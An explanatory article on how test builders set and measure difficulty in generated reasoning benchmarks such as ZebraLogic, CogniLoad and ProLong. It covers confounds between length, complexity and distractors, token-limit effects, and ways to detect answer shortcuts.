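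An early reasoning model, o1-preview, wrote about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per Z3 conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts. Beyond 30 conflicts, its reasoning stopped getting longer. The link between conflicts and tokens suggests that Z3's conflict count reflects part of what makes a puzzle laborious for a model, even though Z3 and the model work very differently.

Lin and colleagues called the decline the "curse of complexity" and suggested that it reflected inherent constraints on the reasoning of current models. Scores have since risen. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score on the official leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7%, by o3-mini at high reasoning effort. That version of o3-mini dates from January 2025, so the leaderboard probably understates what the best models of 2026 can do. The paper's own system,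 in which a language model translates the clues into a formal problem and a conventional solver finds the answer, reached 97.9% with the small open model Devstral Small 2 as translator. With scores this high, the original 1,000 puzzles do little to distinguish strong systems from one another.

### Larger puzzles and longer replies

When a test becomes too easy, the remedy is to raise the difficulty setting. Skaisgiris and colleagues made ZebraExtreme, a set of 400 puzzles with seven or eight houses and up to ten attributes. The largest have about 10^46 possible grids. Their system solved 84.75% of the new puzzles with another small open model, gpt-oss-20b, as translator. When a solver does the searching, most of the remaining difficulty is in reading the clues correctly, which depends much more on their number and wording than on the size of the search space.

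Without the solver, gpt-oss-20b solved none of them because every reply reached the limit of 30,720 tokens before giving a solution. The score therefore doesn't show what the model would have answered with a higher limit.

The effect of the budget is even clearer in the results with the solver. On the largest of the original ZebraLogic puzzles, the system with gpt-oss-20b scored 33.5%. On the smaller ZebraExtreme puzzles, which have at least 10^18 possible grids, it scored 94.2%. The bigger puzzles didn't suddenly become easier. Skaisgiris and colleagues had capped replies at 4,096 tokens for ZebraLogic and 30,720 for ZebraExtreme. (An appendix describes the limits for some methods differently, but the scores fit these figures.)

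The same limit probably explains another odd result. Without the solver, the version of Qwen3-30B trained for long reasoning scored 35.5% on ZebraLogic, while the version that answers more directly scored 70.9%. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may have distracted the model with irrelevant details. But when the reasoning version worked with the solver, its score on the larger puzzles rose from 39.4% to 60.3% with the larger budget. A limit that cuts off long replies would produce that gain, but distraction wouldn't.

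Unfinished replies don't account for every drop in accuracy on larger puzzles, however. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used only the 564 ZebraLogic puzzles on which every model studied completed its reasoning. Accuracy still fell as the grid grew. The replies also got longer, so this comparison can't show whether the models failed because the logic was harder or because they had to write more without making a mistake.

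### Choosing settings by testing models

Structural settings have no natural scale of difficulty. A builder may know that a 9×9 sudoku is harder than a 4×4 one, but not which is a suitable test for a given model, or how hard either is compared with a cipher. Many builders therefore calibrate their generators by running models on the problems.

In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) set a difficulty range for each of 35 types of logic problem. The upper limit was the highest parameter values at which DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini still solved some problems within ten attempts. The lower limit was the lowest values at which ordinary chat models succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time. The upper limit is lenient, because a model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance of at least one success in ten. It hardly restricts the difficulty of yes/no questions, since a model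 that guesses will almost certainly be right at least once.

SynLogic is meant for training in which a model learns by comparing its successful attempts with its failures, so the model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves. Liu and colleagues made an easier version for a model with 7 billion weights, and still had to drop eight problem types because the model never solved them, even after training. Xie and colleagues filter their training questions in a similar way, partly because a question with no successful attempts may be ambiguous or wrong.

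In ReSyn, He and colleagues use calibration to decide which generators to keep. A language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2) writes the generators, eight for each of about 100 keywords. Each generator must produce problems at five difficulty levels, phrase them as questions and check the answers. The same model reviews the code and the questions, then tries to solve problems at each level. The team keeps a generator only if the solve rate falls significantly as difficulty rises, meaning that the downward trend is too strong to be plausibly due to chance (one-sided Wald test, 5% significance level). Most of the generators that failed produced problems that were trivial or impossible at every level. In total, 418 generators passed all the checks.

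The test is a sensible way to discard a setting that does nothing, but it can't show that the remaining settings work as intended. About one in twenty generators with no real trend will pass by chance. A generator can also pass if its solve rate rises between two levels, as long as the overall trend is down. Even a significant fall may come only from longer questions, if that is mainly what a higher level changes.

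### The circularity in calibration

Calibration is circular if the builder then uses the same models to draw conclusions about difficulty. A finding that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets worse as ReSyn's difficulty level rises would be true by construction, because He and colleagues discarded the generators on which it didn't. Similarly, the cap in SynLogic guarantees that DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini has some success at the highest setting for every problem type. Neither project makes such claims, and the circularity does little harm in training, where the builder wants problems suited to a particular model.

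Selecting test problems by how well one model solves them can also distort comparisons between models. If a builder keeps only the problems that one model can sometimes solve, another model gets no credit for solving the others. If the builder instead removes the problems that a model solves easily, as Patel and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini for their maths set, that model will look worse than it should beside models not used in the selection.

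Difficulty defined by solve rate also goes out of date. A version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.8% on the validation problems in SynLogic's easier set before training and 44.4% after training on other problems of the same types. The validation problems had not changed in structure or in the computation they required. He and colleagues discarded generators whose problems Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not solve at any of the five difficulty levels, but a stronger model's scores might have fallen clearly with rising difficulty on some of them.

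A builder can avoid most of this by fixing the structural scale first and measuring solve rates afterwards. Zhou and colleagues counted operations, and Lin and colleagues counted grids and conflicts, without reference to any language model. Accuracy then fell along those scales, which was a real finding because the way difficulty was defined did not guarantee it. If the builder needs calibration to find a useful range, they can choose the settings with one group of models, report results from another, and publish the parameter values so that others can extend the range later.

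### What makes a good setting

A good setting is monotone, which means that raising it never makes the problems easier on average. The number of clues would be a bad setting for logic-grid puzzles, because an extra clue usually makes the puzzle easier even though it adds a rule. A builder can check that a setting is monotone by comparing every pair of neighbouring levels, preferably with several models, instead of relying on one overall trend.

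It should also be possible to change the difficulty setting without changing anything else. The small arithmetic problem allows this if the text contains all five statements, from A to E, and only the question varies. Asking for B takes one operation, C takes two and D takes three. In the leading generators, other things change along with the difficulty. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that more operations in GSM-Infinite require a longer problem. Adding a house in ZebraLogic enlarges the search space, but it also lengthens the text and adds cells to the answer, each of which is another chance to make a mistake.

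A higher setting should do more than lengthen the output. In an early version of Zhou and colleagues' Symbolic set, the problems were so simple that strong models could handle very large numbers of operations. Accuracy dropped suddenly only when the models' written steps filled the output limit, which was about 4,000 tokens for many of them. The team then asked for every variable with a certain value instead of the value of one variable, which made the problems harder at lower operation counts.

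Some increase in reply length is unavoidable, because a model that reasons in writing needs more words for more steps. A builder can record how long the replies are and how many reach the output limit. Running the same problems again with a much higher limit is a better check than looking only at the finished replies, which tend to come from the easier problems. If the scores recover, the limit caused the decline.

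## Separating complexity, length and irrelevant text

When a harder setting also lengthens the text, a drop in score could come from the added complexity or the added length, and the data can't show which. This is called confounding. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) describes an extreme case and a partial solution.

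The ProLong test consists of programs in Prolog, the language used to work out PhantomWiki's answers. A model has to decide whether a query follows from a program's facts and rules, so guessing scores 50%. Because the proof uses every fact and rule, a deeper proof needs a longer program. The median length grows from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22. GPT-5.5, the best of eight reasoning models, dropped to 67% at depth 20, and most of the others scored close to 50% beyond depth 10.

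For four of the models, the team fitted a regression to estimate how much depth and length each contributed to the drop in performance. It attributed nearly all of the drop to length (a coefficient of −1.48) and almost none to depth (−0.15, which could easily be zero). But depth and length had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so small random errors determine how the regression divides the effect between them.

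The team therefore generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about each one at six different depths, much as one can ask for B, C or D in the small arithmetic problem without changing its text. These are the average scores of the four models:

| Depth of the question | Accuracy, original programs | Median length, original programs | Accuracy, shared programs (median 2,604 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
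| 0 | 99.1% | 133 tokens | 85.5% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 tokens | 76.5% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 tokens | 68.3% |

At depth 0, the longer program lowered the score by about 14 points. With the longer program held fixed, increasing depth from 0 to 10 lowered it by another 17. These two drops together account for the original fall of 29 points, and both factors also mattered in a new regression (−0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth).

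These figures still don't fully separate the effects of depth, length and irrelevant text. In the original programs every line is relevant, but a depth-0 question about a depth-10 program makes nearly every line irrelevant. The 14 points therefore reflect both longer text and more irrelevant lines. The 17 points may understate the effect of depth, because deeper questions about the same program leave fewer lines irrelevant.

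### A puzzle with three settings

A factorial design tests every combination of the factors' levels, such as short and long texts with shallow and deep problems, which makes four groups. The long texts contain the same mix of shallow and deep problems as the short ones, so depth can't explain a difference between them. The design can also reveal an interaction, such as length lowering accuracy more when the problems are deep. Every problem counts towards every comparison, so the design needs fewer problems than a separate experiment for each factor.

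Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *CogniLoad*, applied this design to puzzles about people whose clothes, location and other attributes keep changing. Here is a tiny puzzle of the same kind:

> At first, Ida is in the garden and wears red socks. Jon is in the kitchen and wears blue socks.
>
> 1. Everyone in the garden changes into green socks.
> 2. Everyone in the kitchen goes to the library.
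> 3. Everyone wearing green socks goes to the museum.
>
> Where is Ida?

The rules apply in order, so the solver has to track what is true after each one:

| | Ida | Jon |
|---|---|---|
| Start | garden, red socks | kitchen, blue socks |
| After 1 | garden, green socks | kitchen, blue socks |
| After 2 | garden, green socks | library, blue socks |
| After 3 | museum, green socks | library, blue socks |

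Ida is in the museum. If statement 3 had come first, she would still have been wearing red socks and would have stayed in the garden.

CogniLoad has three settings. N is the number of statements, here three. ρ is the share of statements relevant to the person in the question, here two thirds because statement 2 affects only Jon. (The paper's abstract describes ρ as a ratio of distractors to signal, but in the experiments a higher ρ means fewer distractors.) The third setting, d, controls complexity. Raising it adds people, attributes and possible values, and makes the rules longer, so that a rule might apply only to people who are in the library, wear green socks and last ate pizza.

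Statement 2 doesn't mention Ida's socks, so the solution also assumes that they stay green. CogniLoad's prompt doesn't include a rule that unmentioned attributes stay the same, so strictly speaking its puzzles are not well-posed. Most readers would make the assumption without noticing, and GPT-5 solved almost every short puzzle, so the omission can't have affected its results much. But the missing rule may have contributed to some smaller models replying that a puzzle was unsolvable.

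### What happened as the puzzles grew

The team used four values of N from 20 to 250, five values of d from 1 to 10 and seven values of ρ from 5% to 95%, which makes 140 combinations. They gave each of 13 open models 14,000 puzzles. The eight commercial models and the large open model DeepSeek-R1 got about 1,400 each, or ten per combination. All 22 were reasoning models from 2025 or earlier. The table gives accuracy for seven of these models, averaged over d and ρ. The last column is the share of runs at N = 250 that failed because they reached the token limit.

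| Model | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 250 | Reached the limit at N = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| o3 | 99% | 98% | 94% | 68% | 7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 93% | 84% | 44% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 99% | 93% | 76% | 38% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 87% | 56% | 27% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 55% | 38% | 26% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 82% | 21% | 77% |

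Only GPT-5 and o3 scored above 50% at N = 250. Greater complexity usually lowered scores less than greater length did. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by 70 points between the shortest and longest puzzles, but by 40 points, from 88% to 48%, between the lowest and highest d.

Some decline is inevitable, since each statement is another chance to make a mistake. If GPT-5 made mistakes at a constant rate per statement, its 96% at N = 100 would become about 90% at N = 250. It actually scored 76%, or 84% excluding the runs that reached the limit. GPT-5 was apparently less reliable on each statement when the puzzles were longer.

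### From a regression to a length threshold

To compare models, Kaiser and colleagues fitted this formula to each one's results:

P(correct) = σ(β₀ + β_d × d + β_N × log₁₀N + β₁ × ρ + β₂ × ρ²), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

σ is the same type of sigmoid as the one fitted to the GSM-Infinite scores, and it equals one half when x is 0. Because N enters through a logarithm, each doubling of N has the same effect on x. The ρ² term allows accuracy to fall and then rise again as ρ increases.

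GPT-5's coefficients, in the order of the formula, are 17.34, −0.39, −5.11, −7.04 and 5.62. To find the length at which its accuracy should be 50%, we set x to 0 and use the average settings, d = 5.2 and ρ = 0.5:

17.34 − 0.39 × 5.2 − 7.04 × 0.5 + 5.62 × 0.5² = 13.197

log₁₀N = 13.197 / 5.11 = 2.583, so N ≈ 382.

This is a forecast, because no puzzle had more than 250 statements. It also depends heavily on the other settings. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 800 statements at d = 1 and 165 at d = 10. A single "effective context length" for GPT-5 leaves out most of that variation.

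Judging by the coefficients, doubling the number of statements hurts GPT-5's performance about as much as raising d by four. The finding that length hurts most therefore depends partly on the ranges the team chose. If d had gone up to 30, complexity might have hurt most instead.

The factors are added inside σ, but the effect of each on accuracy depends on the others. At ρ = 0.5, the formula predicts that raising d from 1 to 10 lowers GPT-5's accuracy by about one percentage point when N = 20 and by about 65 when N = 250. The formula needs no interaction term to produce this difference, because σ is nearly flat where accuracy is close to 100%.

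Kaiser and colleagues also looked for interactions beyond this. In 17 of the 22 models, complexity and length together did more harm than the formula predicts from each alone. They detected no interactions in GPT-5 or o3, which they consider consistent with the models handling the factors nearly separately. The evidence for this is weak because GPT-5 made only 105 errors in 1,400 puzzles, 84 of them at N = 250, which left little data for detecting an interaction.

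### How separate the settings are

The design guarantees that N, d and ρ vary independently, but each setting can still change several things at once, most clearly d. A model that fails at d = 10 may have lost track of the extra people or misread the longer rules. Longer rules also add tokens to each statement, so the text grows with complexity even when N is fixed. And with more possible values, a guess is less likely to be right, which may explain part of the weakest model's drop from 31% at d = 1 to 8% at d = 10. That model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

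The other two settings, N and ρ, give a puzzle ρN relevant statements and (1 − ρ)N irrelevant ones. Raising N at a fixed ρ therefore adds both kinds, and raising ρ at a fixed N replaces irrelevant statements with relevant ones. No generator can change one count while keeping the other count and the total fixed, because the total is the sum of the two. To separate the effect of distraction from that of longer text, a test builder could fix the number of relevant statements, add irrelevant ones to some puzzles and the same amount of meaningless padding to others, and compare the results.

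Even ρN isn't the reasoning depth, because a statement such as "Everyone in the museum puts on a blue hat" can change what Ida is wearing without affecting where she is.

The token limit distorts the length results for some models. The scoring program counted a run as a failure if the prompt and reply together reached 32,768 tokens. At N = 250, that happened in 268 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 350 runs. It answered correctly in 72 of the other 82 (88%). Those were probably the easier puzzles, but its overall score of 21% clearly reflects how much it wrote more than how well it tracked the changes. The regression doesn't distinguish between the two, and its length coefficient for Gemini 2.5 Pro is the steepest of all 22.

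The limit can't explain the general decline, however. DeepSeek-R1 reached it in only 16 of its 350 longest puzzles and gave a wrong answer in 240.

### How irrelevant text does harm

In CogniLoad, many models did worst when the share of relevant statements (ρ) was 25–50% and better at both extremes, although one would expect fewer distractors to make a puzzle easier. GPT-5 scored 97% at the lowest ρ, 89% in the middle and 91% at the highest. Adding a ρ² term significantly improved the regression fit for 18 of the 22 models. Not every model followed the pattern; Phi-4-reasoning-plus, for example, fell from 59% at low ρ to 45% at high ρ. The mid-range dip was deeper in complex puzzles and mostly disappeared in the longest ones.

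A higher ρ leaves fewer distractors to ignore but more changes to follow, and Kaiser and colleagues suggest that models balance these two demands differently. Another possible reason is that the middle of the range requires the most careful checking. A model that treats every rule as applying to Ida will usually be right about each one when 95% of them apply, as will a model that treats none as applying when only 5% do, but neither approach works at 50%. A builder could measure this by running a simple program that applies every rule to Ida without checking its conditions, and seeing how its score changes with ρ.

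Qin and colleagues used questions about real documents and found that, for texts of the same length, scores fell as the relevant evidence took up a larger share of the text. This fits the left-hand side of CogniLoad's curve, since the median share was only 0.66%. Longer documents also lowered scores much more when the evidence was widely scattered than when it was in one place. Qin and colleagues describe these results as associations because they adjusted for other differences between the questions statistically rather than controlling them by design.

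The content of distractors can matter more than their number. In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, changing only the presentation of each problem. Distractors that resembled the problem lowered scores in arithmetic and especially in analogies, where they suggested a competing rule. They didn't lower scores in chains of linked entities, because the names in the question showed which chain to follow. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that distractors more similar to the question lowered accuracy and made models write longer reasoning, whereas lengthening the distractors didn't lengthen the reasoning. In the extra reasoning, the models seem to have treated the distractors as useful.

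Gupta and colleagues also shuffled the sentences without changing the content or length. Accuracy in arithmetic fell from 89.5% to 76.3% when they shuffled the steps within each problem, and to 55.1% when they mixed the steps of different problems. Scattering distractors among the relevant sentences therefore changes two things, because it adds irrelevant text and also breaks up the chain of reasoning.

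A test can also keep the text fixed and change what the question requires. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), models search a list of words for sequences that meet certain conditions. The task gets harder when models have to check more of the list to answer the question, even if the correct answers stay the same.

### Newer models and finer settings

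*QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates some of the factors that CogniLoad combines in d. Its generator writes logic problems and sets their depth (the number of rules in the chain) and width (the number of "and" and "or" links added to those rules) independently. Adding width might change "Every dax is a lorp" to "Every dax that is also a fep is a lorp or a wumpus". The test has three problems for each of the 960 combinations of four depths, four widths, five distractor counts, four topics and three answers (true, false and unknown).

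Each combination has only three problems, far too few to judge it on its own, but each depth has 720 and each number of distractors has 576. Accuracy fell as depth, width or the number of distractors increased, though distractors lowered it less for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 than for weaker models. Scores also varied with the topic, even when the logical structure was identical. Text length isn't controlled separately, so increasing any of the three settings also makes the problem longer.

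Some newer models seem to handle long texts well. *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning over real-world graphs hidden in long texts, compares contexts of 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 38% and 44% at all three lengths. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 64% and then 60%. This 11-point fall was not statistically significant, but the results don't rule out a real effect of length. The type of distractor, such as essays or computer code, made little difference.

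### The comparison with human memory

CogniLoad's three settings come from cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller introduced in 1988 to explain how the limits of working memory affect learning and problem-solving. Kaiser and colleagues match each setting to one of the theory's three kinds of load: d to intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the material; ρ to extraneous load, which comes from poor presentation; and N to germane load, which is the effort that goes into learning from the material.

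The first two matches are reasonable as labels. The third is much weaker, because a longer puzzle doesn't make anyone learn more, and a model's weights don't change while it solves one. Kaiser and colleagues describe N only as a proxy for conditions that demand germane load, and Gupta and colleagues leave germane load out.

In UiT's *What affects chatbots' ability to solve logical problems?*, a news article from Kaiser's university, Kaiser compares the effects of length, complexity and noise on language models to the effects of cognitive load on people. The effects are similar, but this reveals little about their cause, because almost any system that sometimes makes mistakes will do worse on longer and more complicated problems. People forget what they read a few sentences ago, whereas a language model can draw on the whole prompt at every step, so its errors must have a different source.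 Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that a model's limits are computational and don't come from biological working memory. They tested only language models, so it isn't known whether people would find the puzzles hardest at the same middle values of ρ.

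## Detecting and blocking answers reached by shortcuts

Varying length, complexity and irrelevant text one at a time helps to explain wrong answers. Right answers need checking too, because a model may reach them by a shortcut that skips the inference the test is meant to measure. The classic case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the body language of the people around it. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, use the horse's name for the same problem in tests of language models. Generated tests are especially vulnerable because a flaw in the generator can recur in thousands of instances.

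Shortcuts come in at least five kinds:

- Uneven answer frequencies. If one answer is much more common than the rest, a model can give it every time. VSI-Bench uses templates to write questions about videos of rooms, and Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found that over half of the answers to its counting questions are "2".
- Surface statistics that track the answer, such as the number of rules or the presence of a certain word. The problems about Pim have this flaw. Half of them contain a sentence like "No fep is red" and half contain "Every fep is red", so a model only has to look for the word "No". To block this, the generator could add a second chain of categories that Pim doesn't belong to and give it the opposite ending.
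- Position cues. Some generators make an unprovable statement by taking a valid proof and corrupting one of the lines it depends on. If they always corrupted the last line, a model could check that line and ignore the others. The generator in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) picks the line at random.
- Guessing among few options. On a yes/no question, a guess is right half the time.
- A shorter path. A generator may build a long derivation without noticing a short one. In a problem from the generator LogiNumSynth, the intended solution had five steps, three of which served to derive a certain relationship between two people. DeepSeek-R1 used a fact from the prompt instead and finished in two steps.

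Guessing is the easiest of these to correct for. Pacchiardi and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which in this setting is

κ = (accuracy − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate).

A score of 75% gives a κ of 0.5 on a balanced yes/no test and 0.67 on a test with four equally common options. κ corrects the average score for guessing, but it can't show which right answers were guesses.

### Two samplings of the same logic problems

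In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Zhang, Li and colleagues showed how a model can score almost perfectly without learning to reason. They used BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by present standards and answers without writing any steps. Their problems, called SimpleLogic, resemble RuleTaker's. Each prompt lists some of Alice's qualities, along with rules such as "If smart and cautious, sad", and the model decides whether another quality follows. The qualities are adjectives from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings don't affect the answer.

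The team first showed that BERT could solve these problems in principle. They set its weights by hand so that each layer applied one round of rules, and this version solved every problem up to a depth of ten. Then they trained BERT in the normal way on problems from two sampling methods. The rule-first method draws facts and rules at random and derives what follows. The answer-first method assigns Alice's qualities and then draws facts and rules that fit. Both methods can produce every problem in the family, so a model that had learned to apply rules should do well on either.

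| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Answer-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answer-first | Answer-first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answer-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

Training BERT on a mixture of both kinds didn't solve the problem. It did well on both, but its accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% when the team changed the answer-first method slightly so that more statements had several proofs.

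The number of rules is part of the explanation. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so "yes" becomes more likely as rules accumulate. In the rule-first set, the answer was "yes" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of problems with 80. Zhang and colleagues discarded problems until "yes" and "no" were equally common at every number of rules up to 80. Training on this balanced set raised BERT's accuracy on answer-first problems of depth 6 from 57.3% to 68.1%. BERT had therefore been using the number of rules, but it must have been using other cues too, since most of the gap between rule-first and answer-first problems remained.

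Balancing several features at once sharply increases the number of problems the generator must produce. Suppose a share q of the problems with a certain combination of features have the more common answer. Half of the problems the builder keeps must have the rarer answer, so the generator has to produce at least 1 / (2(1 − q)) times as many problems as the builder needs. Among rule-first problems with 15 facts, q is 0.908, so the generator must produce more than five times as many. If the builder also fixes the average rule length, q rises to 0.975 and the factor to 20. Fixing the number of rules as well raises the factor to about 56.

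A less demanding approach is to make problems in pairs that look almost the same but have opposite answers. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) applies this to rule-first problems and reports weaker links between individual features and the answer, though a model may still find more complicated combinations of features that predict the answer.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their finding extends to other neural models. The evidence is strongest for models trained on problems from the same generator, because they could have learned its quirks. A model that has never seen such problems can't have learned that the answer is usually "yes" when there are 80 rules, although it might infer this from the logic.

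### Searching for shortcuts with simple programs

A builder can check a test for shortcuts by training a program too simple to do the reasoning and seeing whether it still predicts the answers. Pacchiardi and colleagues did this for nineteen tests. Their programs mostly used counts of words and word pairs, yet predicted the answers to several of the tests well. Several of the nineteen tests came from generators, including PrOntoQA, one of the bAbI tasks, and CLADDER, a set of yes/no questions about cause and effect. CLADDER seemed to be among the least open to shortcuts.

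Two years later, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, came to the opposite conclusion about CLADDER. They used a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, and gave it features such as whether the first probability in the text is larger than the second and whether the question contains the word "increase" or "decrease". It answered 87% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84% without reasoning and 94% with it. The random forest scored 100% on one type of question because the generator sets the answer by the wording alone. The answer is "no" if the question is whether one thing affects another, and "yes" if the question is whether one thing doesn't affect another.

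The two studies probably disagree because a word count can't represent which of two numbers is larger. A search that finds no shortcuts therefore rules out only the kinds of shortcut the program could use.

Finding a shortcut that works doesn't show that language models take it. Clarke and colleagues tested whether they do by removing parts of the questions. When they deleted the background conditions and the description of what causes what, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The team concluded that the models are unlikely to be doing formal causal reasoning.

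The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because comparing two probabilities is the correct method when no third factor influences both cause and effect, and a sensible reader might assume there is none if the text doesn't mention one. The second result is stronger evidence, though some of the models' success may still be legitimate. In certain causal structures, one thing can't affect another whatever the numbers are, so anyone who understands the structure can answer without them.

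Brown and colleagues recommend a way to search for shortcuts without a list of features to check. They withhold the essential material, train a language model on four fifths of the questions and answers, and test it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they have tested every question. This measures what a model could learn to answer from patterns in the test, whereas a closed-book baseline measures only what it can already answer without the facts. Without the videos, Qwen2-7B scored 24.7 on VSI-Bench before this training and 42.7 after it, so it gained 18 points from the wording of the questions and the pattern of answers.

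For a fixed set of questions, the main remedy is to delete those most easily answered by shortcuts. Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench, and a trained model's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the videos and from 57.1 to 48.7 with them. A test builder who has the generator can instead correct it and produce new questions.

### Hiding each clue behind earlier ones

Searching for shortcuts never proves that none are left. The alternative is to design problems in which partial information is almost useless. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) probably has the strictest design of this kind. "OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.

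Their problems consist entirely of bits, which are either 0 or 1. The XOR of several bits, written ⊕, is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A monomial is a product of variables, so a monomial of bits is 1 only if all its bits are 1. GF(2) is the number system that contains just 0 and 1 and uses XOR as addition. Each problem has a hidden formula in this system:

label = a₁M₁(v) ⊕ a₂M₂(v) ⊕ … ⊕ aₙMₙ(v)

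Here v is a row of p bits, and the monomial Mⱼ is the product of the bits of v at the positions in a set Sⱼ. The generator draws the d − 1 positions in each set at random. The bit aⱼ turns the term on or off.

The model receives the first g sets and 32 rows of data, and has to name the next set. Each row contains switches, bits and a label. In every row, the switch for the next term is on and the switches for all later terms are off. Earlier terms are on or off at random, and they mask the value of the next term.

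A small case shows how. Let S₁ = {1, 2} and S₂ = {2, 3}, which the model is given, and let S₃ = {1, 4}, which it has to find. In one row all three terms are on and v = (1, 1, 0, 1):

```
M₁ = 1 × 1 = 1
M₂ = 1 × 0 = 0
M₃ = 1 × 1 = 1
label = 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0
```

The third term is 1 in this row even though the label is 0, because the combined value of the earlier terms masks it. Anyone who knows S₁ and S₂ can compute this mask, 1 ⊕ 0 = 1, and remove it by XORing it with the label, which gives 0 ⊕ 1 = 1. Both positions in S₃ must then hold a 1 in this row, which limits them to positions 1, 2 and 4. Suppose the third term is also 1 in a second row, where v = (1, 0, 1, 1). That row limits the positions to 1, 3 and 4. Only 1 and 4 are on both lists, so S₃ = {1, 4}.

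### What partial information is worth

Koplow and colleagues compared four simulated solvers. The first had both the earlier sets (the "history") and the data, the second had only the data, the third had only the history, and the fourth had part of both.

The history alone does not help a solver, because the generator draws every set independently. A solver with only the history must guess among all the possible sets, with a 1 in C(p, d − 1) chance of being right, where C(p, d − 1) is the number of ways to choose d − 1 positions out of p. The experiments used p = 12 and d = 4, which gives C(12, 3) = 220 possible sets and a guessing rate of about 0.45%, compared with 50% for a yes/no question.

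The data alone help very little once there are enough earlier terms. If m of them are on in a row, and each equals 1 with probability ρ, the label matches the value of the next term with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2ρ)^m.

The closer ρ is to ½, the faster the match approaches 50%. The generator therefore puts the same number of 1s in every row, set to bring ρ as near to ½ as possible. For twelve bits that number is ten, which gives ρ = 6/11. Two active earlier terms then reduce the match to 50.4%.

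This guarantee applies to each row separately. All 32 rows depend on the same hidden sets, so a solver without the history might learn something by comparing rows. For example, if two rows had the same earlier switches on and almost the same bits, their masks would probably be equal, and XORing the two labels would cancel the masks. The simulations tested whether such comparisons help in practice. With 31 or more earlier terms, none of the three solvers with incomplete information could do the task, while the solver with complete information still succeeded. That makes a usable shortcut unlikely at these sizes, though a simulation can't rule out a cleverer method. With very few earlier terms there is hardly any protection, and with none there is no mask.

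### The same problems with and without code

Koplow and colleagues then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both at high reasoning effort. The table gives the number of correct answers with and without a tool for running code.

| Earlier terms (g) | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, code | Claude Opus 4.8, no code | Claude Opus 4.8, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
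| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

At the greatest depth, GPT-5.6 Sol got 1% right without code and 88% with it. Four of its six failures with code were server errors.

The team also tested smaller Qwen3-2507 models with 4 billion and 30 billion weights, each in an Instruct version and a Thinking version, which reasons at length. Without code, the 4B Instruct model never beat guessing, and the other three fell to about the guessing rate by 31 earlier terms. With code, both Thinking models still scored well at 31 earlier terms. The Instruct models did better than they had without code, but their scores still fell as the number of earlier terms grew.

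The prompt contained everything the models needed, so missing information can't explain their failures without code. The frontier models also knew the method and could read such a long prompt, since to succeed with code they had to write a program that implemented the method and presumably copy the data into it correctly. Their difficulty was in carrying out the calculation in writing. With 255 earlier terms, about 128 are on in each row, so removing the masks from 32 rows takes roughly 4,000 small evaluations, and a single wrong value flips a label. To get every row right even half the time, a model would have to make fewer than one error in about 6,000 evaluations.

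A further experiment tested whether running the code mattered, or the thinking that goes into writing it. The two Thinking models first used code to solve a problem with 31 earlier terms. The team then left the successful program and its output in the conversation, switched off code execution, and set a problem with 32. The program didn't help the models when they couldn't run it, and neither got more than 0.4% right, even with three chances to revise its answer.

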